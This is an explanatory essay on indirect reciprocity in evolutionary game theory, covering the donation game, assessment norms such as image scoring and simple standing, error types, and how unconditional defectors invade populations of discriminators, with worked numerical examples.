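# How unconditional defectors invade reputation-based cooperation, and how assessment errors change the outcome

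## The donation game, reputations and what it means to invade

Indirect reciprocity is a form of cooperation among people who may never meet twice. Someone helps a stranger, and a third party who sees it or hears about it later helps the helper. Unlike direct reciprocity, in which the person who received help returns it, indirect reciprocity doesn't require the same two people to meet again. It requires only that others learn how people have behaved. Sigmund (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, gives the large-scale example of eBay, where customers rate the people they have traded with, and notes that this simple system supports a remarkable amount of honesty among strangers.

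In the 1980s, the biologist Richard Alexander interpreted moral systems as systems of indirect reciprocity. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) gave the idea the mathematical form that most later work builds on.

People who never help others avoid the cost of helping, so cooperation based on reputation lasts only if a bad reputation costs them more than they save. Observers also make mistakes, so a generous person can end up with a bad reputation and a selfish person with a good one. Researchers use evolutionary game theory to study how much defection and error this cooperation can withstand. In these models, each player follows a strategy, and strategies that earn more spread, either because successful players leave more offspring or because other players copy them.

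### The donation game

Two players are chosen at random, one as the donor and the other as the recipient. The donor can pay a cost c to give the recipient a benefit b, where b is larger than c. If the donor refuses, both get nothing. The worked examples below use b = 5 and c = 1.

In a single encounter, the donor gets −1 by helping and 0 by refusing, so refusing is better for the donor. The recipient has no move that could change either payoff. Yet refusing leaves the two players with less in total, because helping would give the recipient 5.

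When two players each take one turn as donor and one as recipient, each earns 5 − 1 = 4 if both help and 0 if both refuse. If only one helps, the helper earns −1 and the other earns 5. A player earns more by refusing, whatever the other does (5 rather than 4, or 0 rather than −1), although both would prefer mutual help to mutual refusal. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) therefore treats the donation game as a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of this conflict.

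All payoffs below count one turn as donor plus one turn as recipient. In some papers, each player takes only one role per round, with probability one half for each, which halves every payoff but doesn't change the ranking of strategies.

Reputation matters when players play many games, each with a new partner, while others watch. A donor who refuses today still saves 1, but may lose 5 later if another donor has heard about it and refuses to help.

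### Norms: whom to help and how to judge

Nowak and Sigmund gave every player a whole-number score that started at zero, rose by one with each act of help and fell by one with each refusal. A donor helped if the recipient's score was at or above some threshold. Most later models use only two labels, good and bad.

A social norm consists of an action rule and an assessment rule. The donor uses the action rule to decide whether to help. An observer then uses the assessment rule to decide which label the donor now deserves.

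Researchers sort assessment rules by "order", according to how much information the observer uses. An observer with a first-order rule looks only at the act. A second-order rule adds the recipient's reputation, and a third-order rule also adds the donor's reputation before the act. Suppose a donor refuses to help someone with a bad reputation. With a first-order rule, the observer judges this like any other refusal, while with a second-order rule the observer can excuse it as deserved. With a third-order rule, the observer can excuse it if the donor was good but count it against a donor who was already bad.

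Each added piece of information doubles the number of cases that a rule must cover, from two to four to eight. Each case can receive one of two verdicts, so there are 4 first-order rules, 16 second-order rules and 256 third-order rules. Action rules can also depend on the donor's own reputation, which gives 16 action rules. Sigmund counts 4,096 combinations of these with the third-order assessment rules.

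Four assessment rules recur in the literature. Image scoring is a first-order rule, and the other three are second-order. The table gives the donor's new reputation after each of the four possible events.

| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
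| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

The rules give the same verdicts on actions toward good recipients. They differ on actions toward bad recipients, where together they cover every possible pair of verdicts on cooperating and defecting. Simple standing is the most lenient and shunning the harshest. Simple standing and stern judging also belong to the "leading eight", the eight norms that keep cooperation stable when everyone shares the same reputations.

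The names of these rules vary by author. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) introduced the name "stern judging", while Sigmund calls that rule STERN and simple standing MILD. Takahashi and Mashima (2006), in *The importance of subjectivity in perceptual errors*, call shunning "strict discriminator". Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, write each rule as four letters, which give the reputation, good (G) or bad (B), earned by helping the good, helping the bad, refusing the good and refusing the bad. Stern judging is then GBBG.

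### Three strategies

A discriminator helps recipients with a good reputation and refuses those with a bad one. ALLD ("always defect") and ALLC ("always cooperate") are unconditional strategies, which ignore the recipient's reputation. An ALLD player never helps, and an ALLC player always does.

Of the two strategies, ALLD is the self-interested one in the narrow sense that it always makes the choice with the highest payoff in a single encounter. An ALLD player never bears the cost of donating and keeps whatever others give. Whether the player also earns more in the long run depends on how many donors refuse to help players with bad reputations.

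ALLC players help everyone, including defectors. While every player has a good reputation, discriminators and ALLC players behave identically, so ALLC can become more common without lowering anyone's payoff. But each time an ALLC player replaces a discriminator, one fewer player will refuse to help defectors. Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator*, describe unconditional helpers as able to "soften up" a population of discriminators for a later invasion by defectors.

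### Invasion, stability and drift

A rare strategy invades when its players earn more than the players of the common strategy, so that it spreads. For example, a single ALLD player in a large population of ALLC players receives help from everyone and helps no one, so it earns 5 per pair of turns while the others earn 4.

Many models formalize this with the replicator equation. If a share x of the population plays a strategy that earns P, and the population earns P̄ on average, x changes at the rate x(P − P̄). While ALLD is rare, its P − P̄ is close to 5 − 4 = 1, so its share grows.

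An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is one that no rare alternative can invade once it is common. John Maynard Smith's definition, as Brandt and Sigmund restate it, has two conditions. In a population of X players, nobody may earn more by switching to another strategy. And if some strategy Y earns as much against X players as X does, then X must earn more against Y players than Y players earn against each other. ALLD meets this standard against any newcomer who helps even occasionally, because everyone in a population of defectors earns 0, while the newcomer loses payoff by helping and gets nothing back. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) uses a simpler and stricter test, under which every rare alternative must earn less than the common strategy.

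When two strategies earn the same payoff, their shares of the population rise and fall by chance, which is called neutral drift. For example, if nobody makes mistakes and everyone is in good standing, discriminators and ALLC players both earn 4, so either strategy can become common without any advantage.

In a finite population, chance also affects strategies that have an advantage, so modellers use the fixation probability, the chance that a single mutant's strategy takes over the whole population. For a mutant who earns the same as everyone else, this is 1/N in a population of N players. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated 50 players with b = 5 and c = 1, where the neutral value is 0.02. A lone ALLD player among 49 ALLC players took over with probability 0.668. The ALLD player saves the cost of 1. It also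 has 49 potential helpers, while each ALLC player has 48 because nobody can help themselves, and this adds 5/49, or about 0.1, to its advantage. Even with this steady advantage, ALLD dies out about a third of the time, usually because its few early players happen to copy someone else.

Whether a norm is stable depends on which rivals a model allows. Glynatsi and colleagues test a norm only against players with a different action rule, because a lone dissenter cannot change how the community judges when everyone shares the same reputations. In Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's model, all players are discriminators who act on their own opinions, and a rival has a different assessment rule. A player who considers everyone bad therefore acts exactly like an ALLD player, and one who considers everyone good acts like an ALLC player. Sigmund warns that a norm that is stable against other action rules may not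 be stable against other ways of judging.

The calculations also assume that reputations settle much faster than strategies change. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024) explicitly states the common assumption that players reconsider their strategies only after reputations have reached equilibrium. An invader's payoff is therefore calculated after its reputation has come to reflect its behavior.

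### Three kinds of error

Ana is a donor, Ben is the recipient and Cleo watches. Ben has a good reputation, and Ana is a discriminator, so she intends to help him. Cleo judges by simple standing. If all goes well, Ana loses 1, Ben gains 5 and Cleo gives Ana a good reputation. Ana can end up with a bad reputation instead in three ways.

Ana may mean to help Ben but fail, perhaps because she is short of money that day. This is an implementation error, also called an execution or action error. Cleo correctly sees that Ben got nothing and judges Ana bad, as the rule prescribes.

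Cleo may instead make a perception error. Ana helps and Ben gains his 5, but Cleo thinks Ana refused and correctly applies the rule for a refusal.

Or Ana helps and Cleo sees it, but Cleo records "bad" where the rule prescribes "good". This is an assessment error.

Only implementation errors change what Ana and Ben earn from the encounter. Perception and assessment errors affect only Ana's reputation, and they can also help a defector, when Cleo mistakes a refusal for help or records a refuser as good. Implementation errors usually only turn intended help into refusal, since a donor who means to refuse can easily do so, but Fujimoto and Ohtsuki also let intended refusals fail. Glynatsi and colleagues concentrate on refusals that observers mistake for help, because defectors have a reason to misrepresent what they did.

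Under image scoring and stern judging, perception and assessment errors have the same effect on Ana's reputation. Helping and refusing always receive opposite verdicts under these norms, so mistaking one for the other flips the verdict. Under simple standing, the two errors have different effects when Ben has a bad reputation. Both acts then count as good, so Ana is still judged good if Cleo confuses them, but an assessment error gives her a bad reputation.

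From here on, μ is the rate of assessment errors, ε the rate of perception errors and e the rate of implementation errors. If all three are 5%, Ana's help succeeds with probability 0.95. Cleo believes she saw help with probability 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, where the second product is the probability that Ana's attempt fails but Cleo sees it as a success. Cleo then records Ana as "good" with probability 0.905 × 0.95 + 0.095 × 0.05 = 0.8645. So a donor who intends to help still gets a bad reputation more than one time in eight.

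Authors use other letters, and sometimes the same letter for a different thing:

| Work | Assessment error (μ) | Perception error (ε) | Implementation error (e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glynatsi and colleagues | μ | ε with subscript DC | μ with subscript e |
| Peña and colleagues | χ | – | ε |
| Fujimoto and Ohtsuki | e₂ | – | e₁ |
| Kawakatsu and colleagues | uₐ | – | u with subscript e |
| Hilbe and colleagues | – | ε | – |
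| Takahashi and Mashima | – | δ | α |
| Brandt and Sigmund | – | – | ε |

Hilbe and colleagues, and Takahashi and Mashima, also write μ for the mutation rate, at which players switch to a random strategy. This rate is unrelated to errors of judgement.

### Public and private assessment

Under public assessment, the whole population shares one opinion of each player. Modellers usually assume that a single observer judges the donor and that the verdict then spreads to everyone through gossip or a central authority. If Cleo observes Ana and misjudges her, everyone shares the mistake.

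Under private assessment, each observer judges independently and holds their own opinion. If Cleo mistakenly judges Ana to be bad, everyone else still considers Ana good. Takahashi and Mashima call a misperception "objective" when all players share it and "subjective" when each player errs separately.

"A good recipient" therefore means something different in the two settings. Under private assessment, donors and observers each rely on their own opinion of the recipient. Two observers can perceive the same refusal correctly and apply the same rule without error, yet judge the donor in opposite ways because they already disagreed about the recipient.

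A player's goodness is the share of observers who hold a good opinion of that player. It can only be 0 or 1 under public assessment, but it can also lie anywhere in between under private assessment. If 97 of 100 observers think well of Ana, her goodness is 0.97. Modellers record who thinks what of whom in a grid called the image matrix.

Kawakatsu and colleagues also study group-wise assessment, a case between the two in which members of a group agree with each other but may disagree with other groups. Observers can also miss a donor's decision. In the model of Hilbe and colleagues, each bystander learns of it only with a certain probability and otherwise keeps their old opinion. In Nowak and Sigmund's early work, a donor might instead know nothing about a recipient and would then, as Sigmund recounts, give the stranger the benefit of the doubt.

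## Invasion when nobody makes mistakes

Suppose that donors always do what they intend and observers always judge correctly. Donors may still know nothing about a particular recipient. In Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 models, a discriminator knows the recipient's reputation with probability q, and otherwise assumes that it is good and helps. Observers use image scoring, which ignores who the recipient was.

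### How much donors must know

Put one ALLD player into a large population of discriminators who all have good reputations. The discriminators always help each other, so each earns b − c, or 4 in the running example. The ALLD player never pays c, but it gets help only from donors who don't know its reputation, so it earns b(1 − q). It earns less than the discriminators if b(1 − q) < b − c, which simplifies to

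q > c/b.

With b = 5 and c = 1, cooperation resists ALLD only if donors know the recipient's reputation more than 20% of the time. If they know it half the time, an ALLD player earns 2.5 while cooperators earn 4, so ALLD dies out. If they know it only a tenth of the time, an ALLD player earns 4.5 and ALLD spreads.

Nowak and Sigmund noted that the condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology, which states that natural selection favors helping a relative if relatedness exceeds c/b. Here q, the chance of knowing someone's reputation, takes the place of relatedness. The parallel is only formal, because q falls if a group grows or people stop gossiping, while the relatedness of two sisters doesn't change.

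The calculation also assumes that the ALLD player has already refused somebody. A newcomer has no record, so everyone helps it at first, and it must live long enough to lose more from its bad reputation than it has saved by not helping. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, where each player is a donor or a recipient with equal probability in each round, this requires the average number of rounds to exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With b = 5 and c = 1, that is 1.5 rounds if donors know every reputation, 2.3 if they know half and 9 if they know a quarter. As q falls towards 0.2, the required number grows without limit.

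### Cooperation wins, then cycles

Nowak and Sigmund also simulated the game with 100 players and their whole-number scores, which ran from −5 to +5. Each player's strategy was a threshold k between −5 and +6. Players with k = −5 helped everyone (ALLC), and players with k = +6 helped no one (ALLD). Everyone began each generation with a score of 0, so players with k of 0 or less helped strangers and the rest refused them. Each generation had 125 randomly drawn pairs, an average of 2.5 interactions per player. Players then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, with b = 1 and c = 0.1.

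The reported run began with a random mix of strategies. After 20 generations, k = −4, −1 and 0 dominated. By generation 150 almost everyone played k = 0, and by generation 166 every other strategy had died out. The strategy k = 0 is the strictest one that helps strangers, because players who use it refuse anyone who has refused more often than they have helped.

The run ended there because no new strategies could appear. Nowak and Sigmund then let each child switch to a random strategy with probability 0.001, raised the number of pairs to 300 per generation and ran the simulation for ten million generations. The population never settled. Discriminators with k = 0 or −1 persisted for long periods, but players with k = −4 or −5, who help almost everyone, gradually replaced them. Players with k = 4 or 5, who help almost no one, then took over, until strict discriminators returned and drove them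 out. When Nowak and Sigmund removed unconditional helpers from the simulation, cooperation lasted much longer, which is good evidence that these helpers let the defectors in.

They also tried strategies in which donors considered their own score. When donors looked only at their own score and ignored the recipient's, they helped in fewer than 0.1% of interactions. When donors helped if the recipient's score was high or their own was low, cooperation reached 70%, but ALLD was still the most common single strategy because these donors sometimes helped defectors to improve their own score. Brandt and Sigmund showed that cooperation also fails if donors help whenever somebody has just helped them. Such donors help whoever comes next, so a defector loses nothing by refusing, and ALLD takes over from any starting mix.

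All these simulations used a benefit ten times the cost. The running example, with a ratio of five, is harder on cooperation.

### The direct route: too few discriminators

ALLD can spread directly if too few players are discriminators. The threshold share of discriminators follows from the payoffs in Brandt and Sigmund's model with errors set to zero. Let x, y and z be the shares of ALLC players, ALLD players and discriminators. In each round, everyone acts once as donor and once as recipient, with different partners, and another round follows with probability w.

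An ALLC player pays c in every round, which an ALLD player saves. In return, the ALLC player has a good reputation in the next round. This is worth b if there is a next round (probability w), if the donor it then meets is a discriminator (probability z) and if that donor knows its reputation (probability q). On average, ALLC therefore earns more than ALLD by

f = wbqz − c

per round. A discriminator helps on only some share s of its turns as donor. It pays the cost that often and has a good reputation that often, so it earns more than ALLD by sf. Both kinds of helper therefore do better than ALLD if f is positive and worse if f is negative. The dividing line is

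z = c/(wbq).

The average payoff relative to ALLD is (x + sz)f, so under the replicator equation ALLD's share changes at the rate −y(x + sz)f. ALLD's share shrinks if the share of discriminators is above the threshold and grows if it is below, however many ALLC players there are.

For example, suppose that donors know half of all reputations and that w is close to 1. The threshold is then 1/(5 × 0.5) = 40%. If 60% of players are discriminators and the rest are ALLD, discriminators earn 1.86 and ALLD players 1.50, so discriminators take over. If only 30% are discriminators, they earn 0.60 and ALLD players 0.75, so ALLD takes over. The competition is bistable, meaning that either strategy can keep the other out once it is common enough. If q is below c/(wb), the threshold is above 100% and ALLD wins from any starting point.

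Bistability protects defectors as well as discriminators. A lone discriminator in a population of ALLD players can't spread, so the model is better at explaining how cooperation lasts than how it begins. Cooperation began easily in the simulations partly because half of the twelve possible strategies helped strangers from the start.

The threshold is as high as 40% partly because, under image scoring, a discriminator who refuses to help a known defector gets a bad reputation, and other discriminators may then refuse to help that discriminator. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* uses a simpler payoff table without this penalty, in which discriminators always help each other and help a defector only when they don't know its reputation. The threshold in that table is c(1 − q)/(q(b − c)), or 25% for the same example.

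The penalty grows with better information. Under Brandt and Sigmund's formulas, if donors know every reputation, the share of players with a good reputation settles at x/(x + y). In a population of 80% discriminators, 10% ALLC players and 10% ALLD players, half of all players have a bad reputation, although only one in ten is a defector. Without any ALLC players, good reputations disappear, because discriminators who refuse to help get bad reputations and are then refused help themselves. Discriminators can recover their reputations only by helping someone, which they can do when they meet an ALLC player or a stranger.

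### The indirect route: through unconditional helpers

ALLC players help discriminators to recover their reputations, but they also help defectors. Without ALLD players, the shares of discriminators and ALLC players drift, and nothing pushes the share of discriminators back up when it falls. If it falls below c/(wbq), the next ALLD player to appear can spread, even though no mutant could have invaded the original population of discriminators directly. *Robustness against indirect invasions* (2012) treats this as a general problem in game theory and distinguishes between strategies by whether mutants with no advantage of their own can make it possible for mutants with an advantage to invade.

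In the simulations, unconditional helpers may have benefited from more than luck. Sigmund points out in *The Social Life of Automata* (1998) that players with k = −5 almost never refuse anyone, so their scores rise faster than average and they get more help. Brandt and Sigmund's payoffs lead to the same conclusion. When some defectors are present and f is positive, ALLC earns f more than ALLD, while discriminators earn only sf more because they lose their good reputation when they refuse. The few defectors that mutation keeps producing therefore give ALLC an advantage over discriminators.

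Once ALLD has taken over, the cycle can start again only if chance raises the share of discriminators above the threshold. This happened repeatedly in the simulations, which used small populations.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) simulates agents that can't become ALLC players. They used image scoring and treated strangers as good, as in Nowak and Sigmund's model. They always refused bad recipients and learned only whether to help good ones. The agents started as ALLD players and learned to be discriminators. This shows that learners can leave ALLD, but it doesn't test whether the cooperation they reach would survive invasion by the indirect route.

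### Pyrrhic victories

Drift takes time, so it matters how often defectors try to invade. Nowak and Sigmund studied this in a model with two rounds. In each round, everyone is a donor once and a recipient once. Everyone starts with a good reputation, and donors know every reputation.

In a population of ALLC players and discriminators, everyone earns 4 per round. A rare ALLD player gets help from everyone in the first round, but only from ALLC players in the second. If discriminators make up 30% of the population, the ALLD player earns 5 in the first round and 3.5 in the second. Its average of 4.25 is more than 4, so ALLD spreads. ALLD would fail to spread if discriminators made up more than 2c/b, or 40%, of the population.

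As ALLD spreads, however, discriminators start to earn more than ALLC players. In the second round they refuse the defectors and save the cost of helping, and since there is no third round, the bad reputation they get for refusing never hurts them. Discriminators therefore replace ALLC players, and the defectors run out of people to exploit. Josef Hofbauer found that the quantity x((b − c)z − c)/z² stays constant throughout such an invasion, so the outcome can be calculated. If the invasion starts with 30% discriminators, ALLD rises to about 19% of the population and then dies out, leaving 60% discriminators. An invasion that starts with 26% discriminators leaves 87%. Nowak and Sigmund call this a Pyrrhic victory, because the defectors' early success leaves a population that they can no longer invade.

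Defectors win permanently only if the share of discriminators has fallen below c/(b − c), or 25%. It must drift there from 40% without an invasion, because any invasion on the way pushes it back up. Frequent invasions will probably interrupt this drift, but if invasions are rare, the share may fall below 25% before the next one, which then succeeds. Nowak and Sigmund therefore describe ALLD as a mutant that can succeed only if it appears rarely.

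This protection depends heavily on the number of rounds. Nowak and Sigmund's formulas for N rounds give the following thresholds for b = 5 and c = 1:

| Rounds | ALLD can't grow at all if discriminators exceed | ALLD takes over if discriminators are below | Width of the gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.0% | 25.0% | 15.0 |
| 3 | 30.0% | 20.7% | 9.3 |
| 5 | 25.0% | 20.0% | 5.0 |
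| 10 | 22.2% | 20.0% | 2.2 |

With more rounds, fewer discriminators are enough to stop ALLD, but the gap in which failed invasions restore discriminators nearly disappears.

The Pyrrhic victory disappears if players never know which round is the last. When Nowak and Sigmund replaced the fixed number of rounds with a constant probability w of another round, both thresholds moved to c/(wb). Above that value, ALLD declines from the start. Each failed invasion also now slightly lowers the ratio of discriminators to ALLC players instead of raising it, so frequent attempts weaken the population's defences. This happens because refusing a defector now always risks a loss in the next round, so ALLC players earn more than discriminators while the defectors are dying out. Since people rarely know which of their encounters will be the last that anyone hears about, the constant-probability version seems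 closer to ordinary life, and the Pyrrhic victory looks like a special case.

Frequent mutation can protect cooperation in another way. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) reports simulations of repeated donation games between the same partners, in which intermediate mutation rates produced cooperation under conditions where it was otherwise unlikely. The resulting variety of strategies destabilized populations of defectors but left cooperative ones stable. This makes it easier for a population to escape from ALLD, whereas in Nowak and Sigmund's two-round model, frequent invasions make it harder for ALLD to take over.

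### How far the assumptions matter

Everyone in these models starts with a good reputation. Nowak and Sigmund relaxed this in the two-round model by letting discriminators help strangers only with some probability p. If p is below 1, ALLD no longer dies out. With p = 0.9, b = 5 and c = 1, the population cycles around a mix of 54% ALLC, 6% ALLD and 40% discriminators if it starts with enough discriminators. Random shocks can widen these cycles until ALLD takes over.

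They then asked whether selection would favor more or less trust. Helping a stranger lowers a player's payoff by c now and adds b for each discriminator met in the next round, so more trusting discriminators do better once discriminators make up more than c/b of the population. Trust should therefore rise until discriminators help every stranger. This argument holds only if strangers are really new players. An ALLD player who could return under a new name after each refusal would always look like a stranger, and in a fully trusting population it would earn close to 5 per round, compared with 4 for the others.

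Nowak and Sigmund considered a population without defectors, in which everyone plays k = 0 but some players begin with negative scores. They calculated that cooperation eventually becomes universal as long as no more than about 74% of players start below zero.

Indirect reciprocity needs enough rounds for reputations to matter, but Brandt and Sigmund point out that in a small population, players who interact many times will keep meeting the same partners. They can then rely on direct reciprocity instead. A larger population avoids this, but its members usually see a smaller share of the interactions.

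In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, an average of ten randomly chosen players observed each interaction, whatever the size of the population, and each observer kept a private record of everyone's score. The number of pairs per generation was ten times the number of players. Cooperative strategies, those with k of 0 or less, made up an average of 90% of the population with 20 players, 47% with 50 players and 18% with 100 players. Cooperation became rarer as the group grew, even though observation was accurate and the number of interactions per person stayed the same.

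Observers in these simulations missed many events but never got one wrong, and donors always gave the help they intended to give. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later models showed that image scoring can't keep cooperation stable once donors sometimes fail to give intended help.

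## Why image scoring fails once there are errors

*A tale of two defectors* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2003) shows why errors undermine image scoring. One of the two defectors never helps anyone, and the other is a discriminator, who refuses to help only people who have refused others. Under image scoring, both get a bad reputation for refusing.

Without errors, this matters only when defectors are present, because discriminators who all start with good reputations never have a reason to refuse each other. Errors give discriminators a reason to refuse each other even when there are no defectors.

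### How one mistake spreads

Suppose everyone is a discriminator in good standing. Ana tries to help Ben but fails, and an observer who sees that Ben got nothing judges her bad. Dan meets Ana next, refuses her as a discriminator should, and gets a bad reputation himself. Whoever meets Dan will then refuse him. One mistake spreads bad reputations from player to player, although nobody is selfish.

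Under image scoring, discriminators damage their own reputations when they refuse to help players with bad ones. Unconditional cooperators (ALLC) always try to help, so they get a bad reputation only when their help fails or is misjudged. They therefore receive more help than discriminators do, and ALLC spreads. This leaves fewer players who would refuse to help a defector, until unconditional defectors (ALLD) can spread too.

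Suzuki and Akiyama summarize the argument in much the same steps in *Three-person game facilitates indirect reciprocity under image scoring*. Defectors end up invading by the same indirect route as in the error-free models, but in those models ALLC spread largely by drift. With errors, ALLC earns more than the discriminators from the start.

### Half of all reputations turn bad

This advantage is easy to calculate when reputations are public. Suppose donors always do what they intend and observers make assessment errors 5% of the time.

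Under these conditions, a discriminator's new reputation is a copy of the recipient's old one. If the recipient is good, the donor helps and should become good. If the recipient is bad, the donor refuses and should become bad. In one case out of twenty, the observer records the opposite. So if a share h of the population is good, the share after the next round is

0.95h + 0.05(1 − h).

The share of players with a good reputation, h, stops changing at 1/2 for any error rate above zero and below one, because at that point mistakes turn as many good reputations bad as bad ones good. Half the population then has a bad reputation, even though no one has ever refused a good recipient.

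The error rate μ affects only how quickly the share of good players falls toward one half. The distance from one half is multiplied by 1 − 2μ each round. With μ = 5%, the share falls from 100% to 95% after one round and to 67% after ten. With μ = 0.1%, it takes about 350 rounds to fall to 75%. If people have only a few dozen encounters that others hear about, rare errors do much less damage than they do in the long run.

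In the long run, discriminators help half the time and get help half the time, so each earns 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. A single ALLC player among them always helps and has a good reputation 95% of the time, so it earns 4.75 − 1 = 3.75. A single ALLD player has a good reputation only when an observer errs, so it earns 0.25. Discriminators therefore keep defectors out easily, but they earn barely more than half as much as the ALLC player.

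### Why image scoring is never an ESS

These three payoffs lie on a straight line. A player who helps a share s of its recipients in this population has a good reputation with probability μ + s(1 − 2μ), and so earns

bμ + s[b(1 − 2μ) − c].

With the numbers above, this is 0.25 + 3.5s. ALLC has s = 1, ALLD has s = 0, and the discriminators have s = 1/2. If b(1 − 2μ) is larger than c, helping more raises the payoff, so ALLC invades. If it is smaller, helping less raises the payoff, so ALLD invades. If the two are equal, every strategy earns the same and their frequencies can drift. Image scoring is therefore never an ESS, whatever the benefit, the cost or the error rate. With b = 5 and c = 1, ALLC invades when the error rate is below 40% and ALLD invades when it is above 40%.

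The formula contains the number of people a player helps but not who they are. Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein had already made this objection in 2001. They pointed out that only a player's own score brings in help, so under image scoring a player gains nothing by looking at the recipient's score, even though cooperation in the population depends on somebody doing it. They also simulated a population divided into many groups to find out why Nowak and Sigmund's discriminators had done so well. Selection eliminated image scoring unless chance had a very strong effect on which strategies spread, as it does in small isolated groups, or helping reduced the helper's payoff very little.

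### When only intended help fails

Panchanathan and Boyd modeled implementation errors like Ana's, which do more damage than assessment errors because they never give a good reputation to someone who refused to help.

In a population of discriminators with public reputations, the share of good players is multiplied by 1 − e each round. With e = 5%, the share is 60% after ten rounds and 8% after fifty, and it keeps falling towards zero. In *On the stability of cooperation under indirect reciprocity with first-order information*, Berger and Grüne (2016) derive the same decline for any population in which donors look at one past act of the recipient.

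Once the share of good players reaches zero, discriminators help no one and earn 0. An ALLD player also earns 0, so discriminators no longer have any advantage over defectors. An ALLC player still has a good reputation 95% of the time, and 95% of the help that others intend for it succeeds, so it earns 3.56. If observers also make assessment errors 5% of the time, the share of good players settles at 34% instead of zero. Discriminators then earn 1.31, ALLC 3.35 and ALLD 0.24.

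As in the error-free model, less information reduces the damage. Suppose donors know only half of all reputations and help anyone whose reputation they don't know. About 90% of discriminators then keep a good reputation. Under the payoffs that Brandt and Sigmund derive for implementation errors, discriminators earn 3.62 and an ALLC player earns 3.68. ALLC still invades, but so slowly that in a small population chance would matter more than its advantage.

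### How defectors get in

ALLC doesn't completely replace the discriminators. As it spreads, fewer donors look at reputations, so a good reputation is worth less. With assessment errors and public reputations, helping brings the donor b(1 − 2μ)z in return, or 4.5z here, where z is the share of discriminators in the population. This exceeds the cost of 1 when z is above 22%. Below 22%, refusing gives a higher payoff, so discriminators, who sometimes refuse, do better than ALLC players. Without defectors, the population therefore settles at about 22% discriminators and 78% ALLC players.

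Donors now help 98.6% of recipients, compared with 50% when everyone was a discriminator. But helping and refusing now yield the same payoff, so an ALLD player earns 3.94, like everyone else. This holds for any values of b, c and μ that allow such a mixture because, as in the error-free model, a discriminator's payoff lies between those of ALLC and ALLD, so it can equal ALLC's only if all three are equal.

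If chance then lowers the share of discriminators from 22% to 20%, a defector earns 4.05 and an ALLC player 3.95, and ALLD spreads. Discriminators also earn more than ALLC players, so their share can climb back to 22%, but the population now contains more defectors. A chance rise in discriminators has the opposite effect. Brandt and Sigmund show that the population can wander in this way for some time along a line of states in which all three strategies earn the same. On one part of the line, the population recovers from small shocks. On the other part, where defectors outnumber ALLC players in the running example, a small loss of discriminators ends with ALLD taking over the whole population.

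Suzuki and Akiyama conclude that ALLD is the only outcome that can last. That is right if random shocks continue for long enough, but they set no limit on how long a cooperative mixture might survive before then.

### Justified and unjustified refusals

Panchanathan and Boyd's remedy is to condemn only unjustified refusals, meaning refusals to help recipients with good reputations. The economist Robert Sugden had proposed this idea, called standing, in 1986.

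The same calculation shows why simple standing works. With public reputations and 5% assessment errors, a discriminator never does anything that observers should condemn, so 95% of discriminators are good at any time. They help 95% of recipients, get help 95% of the time, and earn 3.8. An ALLC player has the same reputation but also helps the 5% who are bad, gains nothing from it, and earns 3.75. An ALLD player earns 0.48. Discriminators now do better than both, because they can save the cost of helping bad recipients without risking their reputation when observers accept the refusal as justified. Panchanathan and Boyd found standing to be evolutionarily stable, and Leimar and Hammerstein had also found it superior to image scoring.

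Observers need more information to recognize justified refusals. Panchanathan and Boyd point out that image scorers need to know only what somebody did, while players who use standing also need to know something about intent. Brandt and Sigmund (2004), in *Indirect reciprocity, image-scoring and moral hazard*, explain that to judge a refusal, an observer must know the recipient's past, which depends on how the recipient's own recipients had behaved, and so on. Gossip can supply ready-made judgments, but it also makes misperception and manipulation more likely. If judging is costly, leaving it to others is itself a form of defection. Berger and Grüne cite a 2013 result by Suzuki and Kimura that cooperation based on such judgments collapses if building or spreading reputations costs players anything at all.

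Researchers have looked for conditions under which image scoring can survive errors, because it avoids some of these difficulties and because people in experiments often seem to judge in a similar way.

### Refusing late in life

In Fishman's 2003 model, all players start at the same time and play the same fixed number of rounds. Discriminators and ALLC players then form a stable mixture that keeps defectors out. An example with three rounds, public reputations and a 5% rate of implementation errors shows how.

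In the first round everyone is good, so discriminators refuse nobody. In the second they refuse the 5% whose help failed in the first. In the third they refuse everyone who failed or refused in the second, a slightly larger group. Discriminators therefore refuse most often near the end, when a bad reputation has little time left to hurt them. ALLC players and discriminators earn the same when discriminators make up 53% of the population. ALLC does better above that share and discriminators do better below it, so the mixture is stable. An ALLD player in this population earns about 0.6 less per round than the others, because it also refuses in the first rounds, when helping would have raised its total payoff.

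Brandt and Sigmund doubt that this situation is common outside the laboratory, where an experimenter can start everyone at once. People usually join a population one by one and meet others who have been there longer. A newcomer is then as likely as a veteran to meet a bad recipient, so discriminators refuse equally often at every age. This removes the benefit of late refusals, and defectors again earn exactly as much as everyone else whenever the two kinds of helper earn the same. The result doesn't depend on how many rounds players live, on whether discriminators trust strangers, or on whether some strategies have higher error rates than others. It also holds if discriminators help whenever the recipient is good or they themselves are bad.

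Brandt and Sigmund then found a more natural way to make refusals come late, by assuming that people get to know more of the population as they grow older. Young discriminators often meet strangers and help them, while older ones recognize more bad recipients and refuse them. Brandt and Sigmund took the idea from a 2003 model by Mohtashemi and Mui, in which a donor who helps somebody also passes on their own circle of acquaintances.

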